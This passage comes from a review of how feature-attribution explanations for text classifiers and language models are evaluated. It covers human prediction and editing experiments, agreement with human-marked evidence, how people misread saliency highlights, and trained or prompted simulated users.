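Hase and Bansal tested whether seeing explanations for some inputs helps people predict a model's outputs on other inputs shown without explanations. They used two neural networks. The first classified excerpts from film reviews and was right on 81 per cent of unseen excerpts. The second used census records to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and was right 83 per cent of the time. The participants, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions.

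Besides LIME, the study covered four kinds of explanation:

- Anchor, which finds words or values that almost guarantee the output
- a series of edits that ends by flipping the output
- a prototype network, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and displays the closest one
- a composite of all these

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7 per cent of model outputs for reviews and 70.7 per cent for census records. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 points, plus or minus 8.8. No method produced a clear gain on reviews.

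Even the census result is weaker than it looks. Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two kinds of data, which makes ten comparisons. If the explanations were useless and the comparisons independent, at least one would still show a "significant" gain about 22 per cent of the time at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.005, and LIME's p-value was 0.014. The prototype network also showed a gain, of 9.5 points on counterfactual inputs, but it is a separate model designed to display its own reasoning, so its result is little evidence about the effect of adding attributions to an existing classifier.

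If the difference between census records and reviews is real, a likely reason is that every record has the same columns. A participant who learns that a high level of education counts towards a prediction of high income can use that knowledge on the next record. With film reviews, most of the words LIME scores in one review do not appear in the next. Hase and Bansal did not test this explanation.

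Arora and colleagues gave participants much more opportunity to learn. During practice, participants could rewrite a review and watch the model's output and the highlights change within seconds. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's response to about 225 texts. Highlights still did not detectably improve their predictions.

The most informative result comes from the simpler of the two models, a logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Highlights based on those weights are faithful by construction, because they show what the model uses. Yet participants correctly predicted 54.5 per cent of outputs with them and 53.1 per cent without. To predict this model, a person would have to remember many small weights and add them in their head, and practising on 20 reviews is poor preparation for that. So even a faithful attribution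 can fail to improve predictions when the user has to combine too many parts.

### Editing the text to change the output

After each guess, participants in the same study had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its original output. They had to preserve the guest's experience, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but couldn't invent a complaint about the staff. Highlights appeared during the 20 practice reviews but not during the 10 test reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviews for which participants flipped the output.

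| Model and explanation | Practice | Test, no explanations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Word-weight model, no explanation | 8.2 | 15.0 |
| Word-weight model, its own weights | 36.7 | 16.0 |
| BERT, no explanation | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| BERT, weights of a linear imitator | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| BERT, imitator's weights and word lists | 40.6 | 31.6 |

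While the faithful weights were on the screen, participants flipped more than four times as many outputs as the control group. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the weights were removed. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern with smaller effects. A finer measure, the average drop in the model's confidence, provides tentative evidence that users of the word-weight model retained some benefit. The drop they caused was about 3 points larger than the control group's. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5 per cent level in their text, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10 per cent level and gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

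Only one group clearly kept its advantage, and it had also seen lists of the 20 words that the imitator associated most strongly with each class. Its flip rate on test reviews was 18.7 points higher than the control group's (interval 10.8 to 26.6). Its members evidently remembered the lists, since 18 per cent of their insertions during the test contained a listed word. But these lists are global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across all inputs, whereas a feature attribution describes one input. Without the lists, the imitator's highlights gave an uncertain gain of 7.3 points.

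Edits also show whether people use an explanation. With LIME, participants made 67 per cent of their first substitutions among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20 per cent expected if they had chosen words at random. They followed LIME's highlights, but their edits to those words lowered BERT's confidence less than edits guided by Integrated Gradients or the imitator. LIME's poor result is therefore probably due to which words it highlighted rather than to participants ignoring the highlights. A prediction test that records only right and wrong answers could not have distinguished between these two causes.

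### Explaining one word instead of another

GPT-2 chooses its next word from tens of thousands, whereas a film-review classifier has only two outputs. Yin and Neubig argue that ordinary attributions are uninformative for GPT-2's choice because they combine all the reasons for it into one map. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". A plain gradient method gives the highest score to "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but not why the word is "barking" rather than "crying".

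A contrastive attribution compares the model's choice, called the target, with a specified alternative, called the foil. In the version that erases one input word at a time, the score of word i is

Sᵢ = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)],

where q is the model's output for a candidate next word and x is the full input. Erasing "from" should hurt "barking" and "crying" about equally, so the two brackets nearly cancel. Erasing "dog" hurts "barking" more, so "dog" gets a high score. If the foil is "walking", the word that stands out is "stop". The other version tested in the study, gradient × input, multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient of the output. Its contrastive form uses the gradient of the difference between the target's output and the foil's.

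Ten graduate students in machine learning predicted which of two easily confused words GPT-2 had chosen in each sentence. The sentences covered 20 pairs of words, and GPT-2 had chosen correctly in half the sentences. The students made 4,000 predictions, 800 for each of the five conditions. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct.

| Highlights | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
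|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Plain gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Plain erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

The last column matters most because participants who rely on their knowledge of English will predict incorrectly when GPT-2 makes a mistake. Plain erasure helped only when GPT-2 was right. Both contrastive methods also raised accuracy by 4 points when GPT-2 was wrong, which suggests that participants learned something about the model and did not merely become more confident in the correct word.

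Yin and Neubig report that contrastive highlights did significantly better than plain ones, based on a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and word pairs. But the gaps are only 1.6 and 1.5 points, which is small for a study of this size. With 800 independent judgments per condition, the standard error of such a gap is about 2.4 points, and reliably detecting a gap of 1.6 points would take about 13,600 judgments per condition. Accounting for how difficult each word pair is can reduce the error, but probably not by enough to make the ranking secure. Even the largest gain over no highlights, 4.2 points, is less than two standard errors. The idea behind contrastive attribution is sound, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

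### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ in model, participants, task and display, so comparing their main results reveals little. Comparisons within a study are more reliable.

A simple model is easier to explain, but in the hotel-review study it was not easier to predict. The word-weight model's highlights helped far more with editing than LIME or Integrated Gradients did for BERT, but had no detectable effect on prediction. The imitator's highlights also beat both methods on BERT itself. In the word-weight model, the imitator and the word lists, each word counts the same way in every review. The census columns are similarly regular. LIME describes BERT's behaviour around a single review, and its scores may not apply to the next one. People seem to learn from attributions when a feature keeps the same meaning from one input to another.

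Active editing did not improve participants' predictions, even though it gave them extra queries. It did reveal a benefit, because lowering the model's confidence takes less knowledge than predicting its output. A participant needs to know only one or two words that matter to lower the confidence, whereas prediction requires weighing those words against everything else in the review. Users may therefore have learned something about the model even if their predictions do not improve.

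If contrastive highlights do have an advantage, it comes from matching the explanation to the question. Participants had to choose between two words, and the highlights addressed that choice. In the film-review study, by contrast, LIME explained one review and participants then had to judge a different one.

Keeping the explanation in view probably mattered more than any of this. Participants could name the class when the fragments were on the screen, visible highlights helped them edit, and GPT-2's highlights accompanied every test sentence. The benefits shrank or vanished when participants had to rely on memory. Hase and Bansal suspected this effect when their prototype explanations helped only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation and input appeared side by side. But explanations that stay in view can also leak the model's output, as they almost certainly did in the fragment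 task.

The size of the highlighted unit may also contribute. In the fragment task, LRP did better with phrases than with single words, and Hong and Roth later found that quoting a whole sentence helped a simulated user far more than naming a word.

### No comparable test on recent models

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to report an experiment in which people use feature attributions to predict a language model. The closest attribution study is by Hong and Roth, who explained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but their user was another language model, and they leave open how closely its predictions match human ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, recruited 28 people but gave them a model's written explanations of its own answers rather than attributions. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025)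 showed people highlighted words and interviewed them about their reasoning, but did not test whether they could predict the model.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* points out that human studies are difficult to scale, but cost alone hardly explains the lack of them for current models, since the whole hotel-review study cost about 4,000 dollars. Designing the study is a harder problem, because a current model may answer with several paragraphs, which participants can't be expected to predict word for word. The two-choice format from the GPT-2 study could be adapted by showing participants two complete answers and asking which one the model gave. Until someone runs such a test, the gains and failures in the older studies can suggest hypotheses about current models but can't provide estimates for them.

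### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness to people

If a deletion test could identify the attributions that help people most, researchers would need far fewer human experiments. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Dong Nguyen, 2018) compared deletion measures with an experiment in which online workers guessed a classifier's output from a text with its most relevant words highlighted. The two kinds of evaluation correlated moderately. But Hase and Bansal point out that participants saw explanations of the same outputs they had to predict, so the highlights may have helped by revealing the output. Two later studies used images to test the relationship between deletion scores and usefulness to people.

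*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict an image classifier's output. In each of three rounds, they studied five examples and then predicted the output for seven new images. Explanations appeared only on the examples, which participants could look back at during the test. Separate groups saw explanations from different attribution methods, no explanation, or a control map that marked visually striking regions without using the classifier.

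Their measure, utility, is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them.

A value of 1 means no benefit. The researchers combined the values from the three rounds and compared six attribution methods in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Best attribution method | Control map |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies, with a classifier that relied on the background | 1.34 | 0.95 |
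| Leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot easily tell apart | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Two species of fox that the classifier often confused | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Attributions helped participants in the first two scenarios but not in the third. The best method also varied by scenario. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's late layers, ranked first for wolves and huskies. A simple gradient map was among the weakest methods on that task but among the best for leaves.

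Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a deletion score based on removing pixels instead of words. They found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods that helped people least were among the best on deletion. Only 12 data points come from scenarios in which attributions helped (six methods in two scenarios), so the strength and even the sign of the correlation are uncertain. Anyone who uses a deletion score to choose an explanation for people assumes a clear positive relationship, which this experiment did not find.

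*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared automatic scores for heatmaps with people's accuracy at judging a classifier's labels. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. The automatic scores measured how well a heatmap overlapped with a box that a person had drawn around the object. Correlations between these scores and participants' accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

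That result is weaker evidence than it appears. On everyday photographs, participants were right 72.6 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 72.4 per cent with the confidence score alone, and 72.1 per cent with a heatmap from a program that ignored the classifier. If heatmaps barely affect decisions, no score computed from the heatmaps can predict those decisions well. The task also measures whether people can tell if a label is correct. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on text in which explanations improved the joint accuracy of people and AI by making people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right, so people can become more accurate without understanding the model any better.

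Of the two image studies, the one by Colin and colleagues is more relevant to text because it actually tested prediction and used a deletion score. Their explanation for the failure on foxes applies only partly to text. They propose that a heatmap shows where to look but not what matters there, so a highlight on a fox's ear does not show whether the classifier uses the ear's shape or its colour. A highlighted word is easier to interpret because the reader can see which word it is.

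Highlights on text also fail to show how a word combines with its neighbours. In the study by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, one reviewer complained that a pair of tongs was "not what I wanted" and that the handles didn't fit comfortably. LIME listed "wanted" and "comfortably" as evidence for a positive prediction and "not" as evidence against it. Those scores may accurately describe how the classifier responds to single deletions, but a reader who sees the three words in a list cannot tell that "not" belongs to "wanted". A deletion test would give the same score to that list and to the same words highlighted in their sentences.

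## Ratings, human-marked evidence and misread highlights

Prediction experiments take a lot of participants' time and need carefully balanced inputs, so many researchers give people easier tasks. They ask people to rate explanations or choose between them, or they compare attribution scores with words that people have marked as evidence. Other researchers have tested whether people interpret highlights correctly and how highlights affect their decisions.

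### Ratings and preferences

Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company about MExGen, their system for explaining summaries and answers. Participants read a news article and a small model's summary of it, then compared pairs of highlighted versions of the article. For each pair, they said which version better explained how the model had generated the summary and which they preferred. The articles came from a pool of ten.

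In some pairs, the two attributions differed only in the number they explained. Participants judged scores based on text similarity to be the better explanation in 57 per cent of these comparisons, and scores based on the model's log probabilities in 35 per cent. They also preferred the similarity scores by 64 to 31 per cent. Log probabilities had done better in the deletion tests, however, and did well with every measure of change the researchers used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log probabilities whenever a model provides them.

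Other pairs compared attribution algorithms, including PartitionSHAP, the existing SHAP implementation that had done worst in the deletion tests. The table shows each method's deletion score for the same model and type of article, and the practitioners' ranking of the methods by how well they seemed to explain the summary.

| Method | Deletion score | Practitioners' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| L-SHAP | 13.8 | 3 |
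| C-LIME | 13.6 | 1 |
| PartitionSHAP | 9.4 | 2 |

Only the difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57), although their deletion test results clearly differed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the survey as consistent with their automated evaluation, but this description is hard to reconcile with the survey ranking. They also acknowledge that the survey measured how well a method seems to explain the model, not whether it does.

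Participants had only an article, a summary and some highlights, so the obvious strategy was to favour the version that highlighted passages resembling the summary. An attribution based on text similarity may do well under that strategy even if it describes the model less accurately.

In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that lets users decide which words share a score. Ten people used it to create explanations for tasks such as answering questions and classifying reviews. Four experts then compared sets of three explanations of the same output and chose the one they found most informative about the model's reasoning and whether its answer was correct. They chose the human-made grouping 64 per cent of the time, MExGen 28 per cent and PartitionSHAP 8 per cent. With four experts and ten sets, there were about 40 choices at most, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that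 the sample was small.

Someone who can regroup the words and recompute the scores may also stop when the explanation looks right, which selects for plausibility. Boyle and colleagues anticipated this and built a deletion curve into the tool. In their worked example, a model advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Splitting two highlighted sentences into phrases made the explanation clearer and raised its fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. Human-made groupings can therefore be faithful, but the experts' choice of a grouping is not evidence that it was faithful.

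The four novices among the ten users rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 from users with machine-learning experience. Yet the novices gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the model, compared with 5.8 from the experienced users. That difference means little with so few novices, but nobody tested whether they had understood the model, which is a general problem with such ratings.

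*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests FeatureSHAP, a method that scores units such as one requirement in a prompt or one block of code. The 37 survey participants included 18 doctoral students and 7 people from industry. Each rated the highlights for six outputs of GPT-4.1-nano, three generated programs and three code summaries. The median rating was 4 out of 5 both for whether the darkest parts were the most important and for whether the highlights were useful. On one code-generation example, the median rating for whether the darkest parts were the most important was only 3.

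A rating of 4 is hard to judge without a rival method or random highlights for comparison. Vitale and colleagues also label the first question "faithfulness", but the answers are people's opinions of an explanation, which always measure plausibility.

A separate test in the same paper comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant passage into each prompt, kept only the cases where the model's output stayed identical, and checked whether the passage scored near zero. FeatureSHAP gave it 0.01 to 0.05 on average, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for random scores. But the test is nearly circular, because FeatureSHAP works by deleting parts of the prompt.

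### Agreement with human-marked evidence

Some datasets come with annotations in which people have marked the words that justify the correct answer. A researcher can compare these with the words that an attribution method ranks highest, usually with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the words the method highlights that people also marked, and recall is the share of the words people marked that the method also highlights. This check is inexpensive because it needs no new participants.

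The trouble begins when the model relies on the wrong words. Suppose that every film review mentioning a festival in a classifier's training data was positive, and that the classifier now gives "A tender, beautifully acted festival film" a 0.92 probability of being positive. With invented numbers:

| Word | Marked by people | Fall in probability when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| tender | yes | 0.02 |
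| beautifully | yes | 0.03 |
| acted | no | 0.00 |
| festival | no | 0.47 |
| film | no | 0.01 |

A faithful method picks "festival" and "beautifully" as its top two words. Only one matches the human-marked words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A program that ignores the classifier and looks up positive words in a dictionary picks "tender" and "beautifully" and scores 1 on all three. The check gives the higher score to the program that doesn't reveal the classifier's flaw, although finding such flaws is a main reason for using attribution.

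Something similar happens with real models. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the chosen words matched those marked by people, and how masking the chosen words affected the model's answers. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Before further training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters was right only 31 per cent of the time, and masking every word of both sentences never changed its answer. Yet the words that a simple gradient method chose for this model had an F1 of 46.5 per cent against the human-marked words, compared with 26.5 per cent for random words.

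The two measurements are not fully comparable. Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement using attributions for the correct label, even where the model would have given a different one. Masking can also change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Still, the attributions agreed fairly well with people on a task where the model's answers barely depended on the text.

Ranking methods by agreement can also contradict ranking them by faithfulness. In another task, a Llama 2 model identified people's medical occupations from short biographies and was right 87 per cent of the time. Fayyaz and colleagues compared the model's own list of important words with the words chosen by gradient × input.

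| Source of the words | Agreement with people (F1, %) | Answers changed by masking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own list | 49.8 | 20.6 |
| Gradient × input | 37.8 | 37.4 |
| Human annotations | 100 by definition | 50.5 |
| Random words | 22.0 | 15.9 |

The model's own list was closer to the human-marked words, but masking it changed only slightly more answers than masking random words. Masking the human-marked words changed the most answers, so on this task the model relied on much of the evidence that people would use, and gradient × input missed some of it. Agreement with human-marked words is more informative when the model relies on them, but the masking test was needed to establish that it did here.

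Agreement depends on the model as well as the method. As Fayyaz and colleagues trained three models further on two of the tasks, agreement for gradient × input rose with the models' accuracy, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.98. The attribution method had not changed, so the models had probably learned to use the relevant words.

The comparison is therefore better suited to testing models than attribution methods. If a separate test has shown that a method is faithful, low agreement is a useful warning that the model relies on something like "festival". Without such a test, low agreement could be due to either the method or the model.

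### How people read highlights

People who present highlights assume that readers will take a darker word to have mattered more. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested this assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word coloured according to its score. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

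The scores were random, so ratings should have depended only on colour. Colour did have by far the largest effect, but other factors also shifted the ratings:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to a length of about eight characters. The likely reason is that a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words expressing strong sentiment seemed more important, apparently because participants mixed in their own view of what mattered.
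- A word seemed less important if other words in the sentence were darker.
- Words in long sentences seemed less important.
- Ratings rose gradually over the course of the 150 sentences.

Some participants knowingly gave ratings that contradicted the highlighting. One gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why punctuation would matter, although they had noticed that the colour marked it as important. This is a problem for anyone using attribution to find unexpected behaviour, because people may dismiss the highlights that would reveal it.

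Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Only word length distorted ratings in all three experiments. The distortions were small compared with the effect of colour, which moved ratings by roughly ten units on the scale of the fitted statistical model, while word length moved them by about one at most. They could make the lower-scoring of two words with similar scores look more important, but would rarely hide a word that clearly had the highest score.

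The third experiment also tested two remedies. The first used the statistical model from the original experiment to predict which words people would overestimate or underestimate, and made their colours lighter or darker to compensate. This stopped ratings from rising over time but replaced the original word-length distortion with a different one. The second was a bar chart with bars of equal width, one for each word. It removed the effect of word length but not the effect of darker words elsewhere in the sentence, which Schuff and colleagues had expected it to fix. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies.

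Bars seem safer than coloured text for comparing attribution methods. Coloured text could make one method's scores look stronger only because that method tends to select longer words.

Highlighting one word can also change how important its neighbours seem. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected importance ratings from 100 online workers for words in Wikipedia sentences. With random saliency scores, a darkly highlighted "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people treat "New York" as a unit. A dark neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important by contrast.

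The evidence for these neighbour effects is weaker than for the effect of word length, which this study also confirmed. Two of the three significant neighbour effects only just passed the 5 per cent threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). When Jacovi and colleagues used SHAP scores instead of random ones, neighbours again affected the ratings, but within phrases the effect came from the word on the right instead of the left. Neighbours probably matter, but a designer couldn't yet predict in which direction. Scoring whole phrases would avoid the problem within a phrase, since "New York" would have only one colour.

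### What highlights do to decisions

People can read highlights correctly and still make worse decisions because of them. A highlight shows which part of the text influenced an answer, not whether the answer is right. If a model takes a wrong date from a document, a faithful attribution will highlight that date, and the reader may take the highlight as support for the answer. Similarly, one of Vitale and colleagues' participants said they might accept generated code that handled the highlighted requirements well and fail to notice that it ignored the rest.

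*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) examined how explanations affect people who work with both correct and incorrect AI answers. The study had 136 online participants and used an AI that answered questions about short texts and was wrong half the time. Depending on the condition, participants received highlights from Integrated Gradients or a version of LRP, highlights drawn by other people, a written explanation, or no explanation.

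Participants found the human-drawn highlights more helpful than the machine-generated ones. The human-drawn highlights were in effect a placebo, because they showed what people considered relevant and overlapped little with the machine-generated ones. A high helpfulness rating therefore can't establish that people learn anything about the model from an attribution.

Participants tended to perform worse if they trusted the AI more, were more satisfied with the explanations or found them more helpful. Integrated Gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but participants who saw its highlights performed best on average. Pafla and colleagues call this the dilemma of AI errors, meaning that a helpful explanation can lower performance when it supports a wrong answer.

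The study does not prove that this happened. Performance did not differ significantly between conditions, so the study did not show that any kind of explanation made people worse at the task. Causation could also run the other way, since participants who failed to notice the AI's errors had less reason to distrust it or its explanations. Distrust is also more useful when an AI is wrong half the time than when it is more accurate. The safer conclusion is that satisfaction and performance can diverge, so a study of decisions needs to measure performance directly.

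### Matching the check to the claim

| Check | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Ratings and preferences | People find the explanation convincing or pleasant to use |
| Agreement with human-marked words | The method selects the words that people would select |
| The same, with a method already shown to be faithful | The model relies on evidence that people consider relevant |
| Importance ratings for words with known scores | People can read the display |
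| Decisions about correct and incorrect outputs | The explanation helps people decide when to accept an output |

Researchers still need a prediction experiment, or a similar test of what participants have learned, to claim that people understand the model better. The reading studies can improve those experiments. Before the prediction task, a researcher could show participants two highlighted words and ask which has the higher score. If many answer incorrectly, a small simulation gain may be due to the display rather than the attribution.

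A simulated user can receive the same scores as text, for example "moving: 0.55". It then has no coloured areas to compare, so it may avoid the distortions caused by the size of a word's box or the shade of its neighbours, although neither Schuff and colleagues nor Jacovi and colleagues tested this. Distortions that come from beliefs about the task could remain, because a language model, like a person, may discount a high score for a full stop. If a simulated user gains more from an attribution than people do, the format may explain part of the difference. Giving some human participants numbers or bars instead of colours would help to show how much.

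## Building a simulated user

Researchers build a simulated user either by training a model to predict the analysed model's outputs, with explanations as part of the training data, or by prompting an existing language model with examples and explanations to make the same predictions. Both methods yield a simulation gain, but the gains mean different things, and the two methods gave conflicting results in the one study that tried both on the same attributions.

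### Training a student on highlights

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the analysed model the teacher and the simulated user the student. Their main teacher was a BERT classifier that was right about 93.5 per cent of film reviews. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the teacher on a set of reviews and record its outputs.
2. Run an attribution method on the same reviews and highlight the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens in each.
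3. Train one student on the reviews and outputs, and another on the reviews, outputs and highlights.
4. Give both students new reviews without highlights, and compare how often each matches the teacher.

The highlights are absent at test time, so they cannot leak the answer. Fixing the highlighted share at 10 per cent stops a method from looking better just because it highlights more.

A student cannot look at highlights as a person would, so the researchers had to build them into the training. One method adds a penalty:

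total loss = prediction loss + λ × KL(highlights ‖ student's attention).

The student's attention is a set of weights that control how much the student draws on each token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is small when the student attends mostly to highlighted tokens. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other method gives the student a second task, marking which tokens the explanation highlights, in the hope that this improves its predictions.

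Pruthi and colleagues first tried both methods on explanations that ought to help: passages in film reviews that people had marked to justify their verdicts. With 600 training reviews, the attention penalty raised accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent, while the marking task needed more reviews before it helped. Randomly deleting some of the marks lowered the students' accuracy, which had a correlation of −0.72 with the amount deleted. So the benefit of the attention penalty, at least, depends on the quality of the explanations.

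They then compared seven attribution methods with three controls: no highlights, random highlights, and a code that highlights the first tenth of the review if the output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. The table shows how often two of the students matched the teacher. One was a BERT model, which learned through the attention penalty. The other was a recurrent network, an older kind with no attention, which learned through the marking task.

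| Highlights | BERT student, 1,000 reviews (%) | Recurrent student, 4,000 reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| Code for the output | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Teacher's attention weights | 93.9 | 78.1 |

The teacher's attention weights helped most across all students, followed by Integrated Gradients. The BERT student reached 92.6 per cent with 1,000 reviews highlighted by Integrated Gradients, the same as with 2,000 reviews without highlights.

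The two columns differ on how well the test resists useless explanations. The code badly misled the BERT student, which learned to attend to the opening of each review. But it raised the recurrent student's accuracy by 6.3 points, slightly more than LIME did, and random highlights raised it by 4.7. The paper does not mark either gain as statistically significant, but they suggest that much of LIME's 6-point gain came from practising a second task, whatever the highlights contained. With a trained student, it is therefore safer to measure an attribution method by its advantage over random highlights, which here is 1.3 points for LIME and 3.0 for Integrated Gradients.

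The gain also depends on how much training data the student gets. In a question-answering experiment, the teacher explained its answers by linking phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing. These explanations, which are not attributions, improved the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but gave no benefit with 16,000. A student that sees enough of the teacher's outputs can learn its behaviour without explanations, so a gain is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the number of examples.

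Different students ranked the attribution methods similarly but not identically, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.52 over all pairs of students and training methods. The correlation with deletion tests was lower, at 0.39. LIME came first in both deletion tests but was among the least useful methods for the students. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that LIME does well on deletion because it derives its scores from altered texts much like those in the test. A small experiment with 30 crowdworkers found no significant differences between highlights.

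### Agents that also see the explanation at the test

Chen and colleagues' SimEvals keep the explanation visible during the test. The researcher first records what a participant would see for each question, such as an input and its LIME scores, along with the correct answer. The researcher then trains a separate model, called an agent, on many such pairs for each candidate explanation. The agent's accuracy on unseen questions measures how much the displayed information helps answer them.

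Any question with a known answer can serve as the task. In one task, the agents had to predict whether the analysed model's output would rise if a given feature increased. In another, they had to judge whether the model's training data contained a particular error, in which someone had replaced missing ages with the average age. The agents reached the following accuracies in the most generous settings, with 1,000 training examples for the first task and 1,000 explained data points per question for the second.

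| Question | LIME (%) | SHAP (%) | No explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the output rise if this feature increases? | 99.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| Do the training data contain the missing-age error? | 75.9 | 100 | 67.3 |

LIME does better on one task and SHAP on the other, so a simulated user has to perform the task that the explanation is meant for. The first task is to predict how the output changes when a feature's value increases. LIME does better here because its coefficient approximates the slope at the feature's present value. A positive SHAP score means that the present value raises the output compared with a baseline, but a higher value may not raise it further.

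Forward simulation is a less convincing use of this design. On census records, an agent with LIME scores correctly predicted 94.2 per cent of the model's outputs after 16 training examples and all of them after 100, compared with 82.3 and 85.7 per cent without explanations. But the agent had the LIME scores for each output it was predicting. Because those scores approximate the model around that input, the agent could probably infer the output from them. Chen and colleagues set out to reproduce Hase and Bansal's task, but the participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test saw no explanations for the test items. The agent's near-perfect accuracy is therefore better evidence that LIME scores encode the output than that they help anyone learn about the model.

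All these experiments used tabular data, where every record has the same columns, so the agent can receive the scores as a fixed-length list. Texts vary in length and vocabulary, so an agent for text would need to receive the scores differently and would probably be a language model.

### Searching for useful properties

If LIME beats SHAP in such a test, the result still doesn't show which feature of LIME's scores made the difference. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore construct attributions with chosen properties instead of comparing existing methods. Their procedure, XAIsim2real, works as follows:

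1. Choose properties and write each one as a formula. Sparsity counts the non-zero scores. Robustness measures how little the scores change between similar inputs. Faithfulness measures how well the scores, multiplied by the feature values and added up, reproduce the output at nearby inputs.
2. Choose a function to explain and a task for the user.
3. Search for the attribution that has the chosen property and is otherwise as faithful as possible.
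4. Train a simulated user on a few examples of the task, with the attributions.
5. Test it on new examples, and compare its accuracy across properties.
6. Take the most promising combinations to real participants.

The simulated user is a decision tree that makes at most two checks in a row, because people would struggle to learn more complicated logic in one session. It learns from only 10 examples and rounds every number to one significant figure. One version can combine all the scores into a weighted sum, while the other uses only the two largest, to imitate a person under time pressure. A neural network has no such limits unless someone adds them, so a decision tree makes the assumptions about people easier to inspect and change.

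The best kind of attribution depended on the task. Faithful attributions were best for detecting whether the function had used a forbidden feature, since they recorded even slight influences. Robust ones were best for predicting the effect of a change to the input when the function followed a general trend with small local wiggles, because they describe the trend rather than the wiggle at one point, which is what a faithful attribution describes. This resembles the older human experiments, in which people seemed to learn from attributions when a feature kept the same meaning across inputs.

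The forward-simulation result is nearly true by construction. Nofshin and colleagues give the simulated user the weighted sum of the features as one of its inputs, and they call an attribution faithful if that sum reproduces the output. A user who receives the sum will therefore predict well with faithful attributions. The limited user prefers sparse attributions for a similar reason. When most scores are zero, the two largest can contain nearly all the information in the attribution.

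The researchers analysed short formulas they had written themselves rather than language models, and the follow-up experiment with people confirmed only some of the predictions. XAIsim2real is most useful for generating hypotheses, such as that people who use text attributions to predict the effect of an edit need consistent scores more than exact ones.

### Prompting a language model: ALMANACS

A prompted simulated user needs no training. The researcher converts the attribution to text, puts it in a prompt with examples of the analysed model's behaviour, and asks for a prediction. The control prompt is the same but without the attribution. Poché and colleagues used this setup with LIME scores on the learning examples and found small gains for most simulated users. The gains may have been small because the simulated users could answer from prior knowledge of the task.

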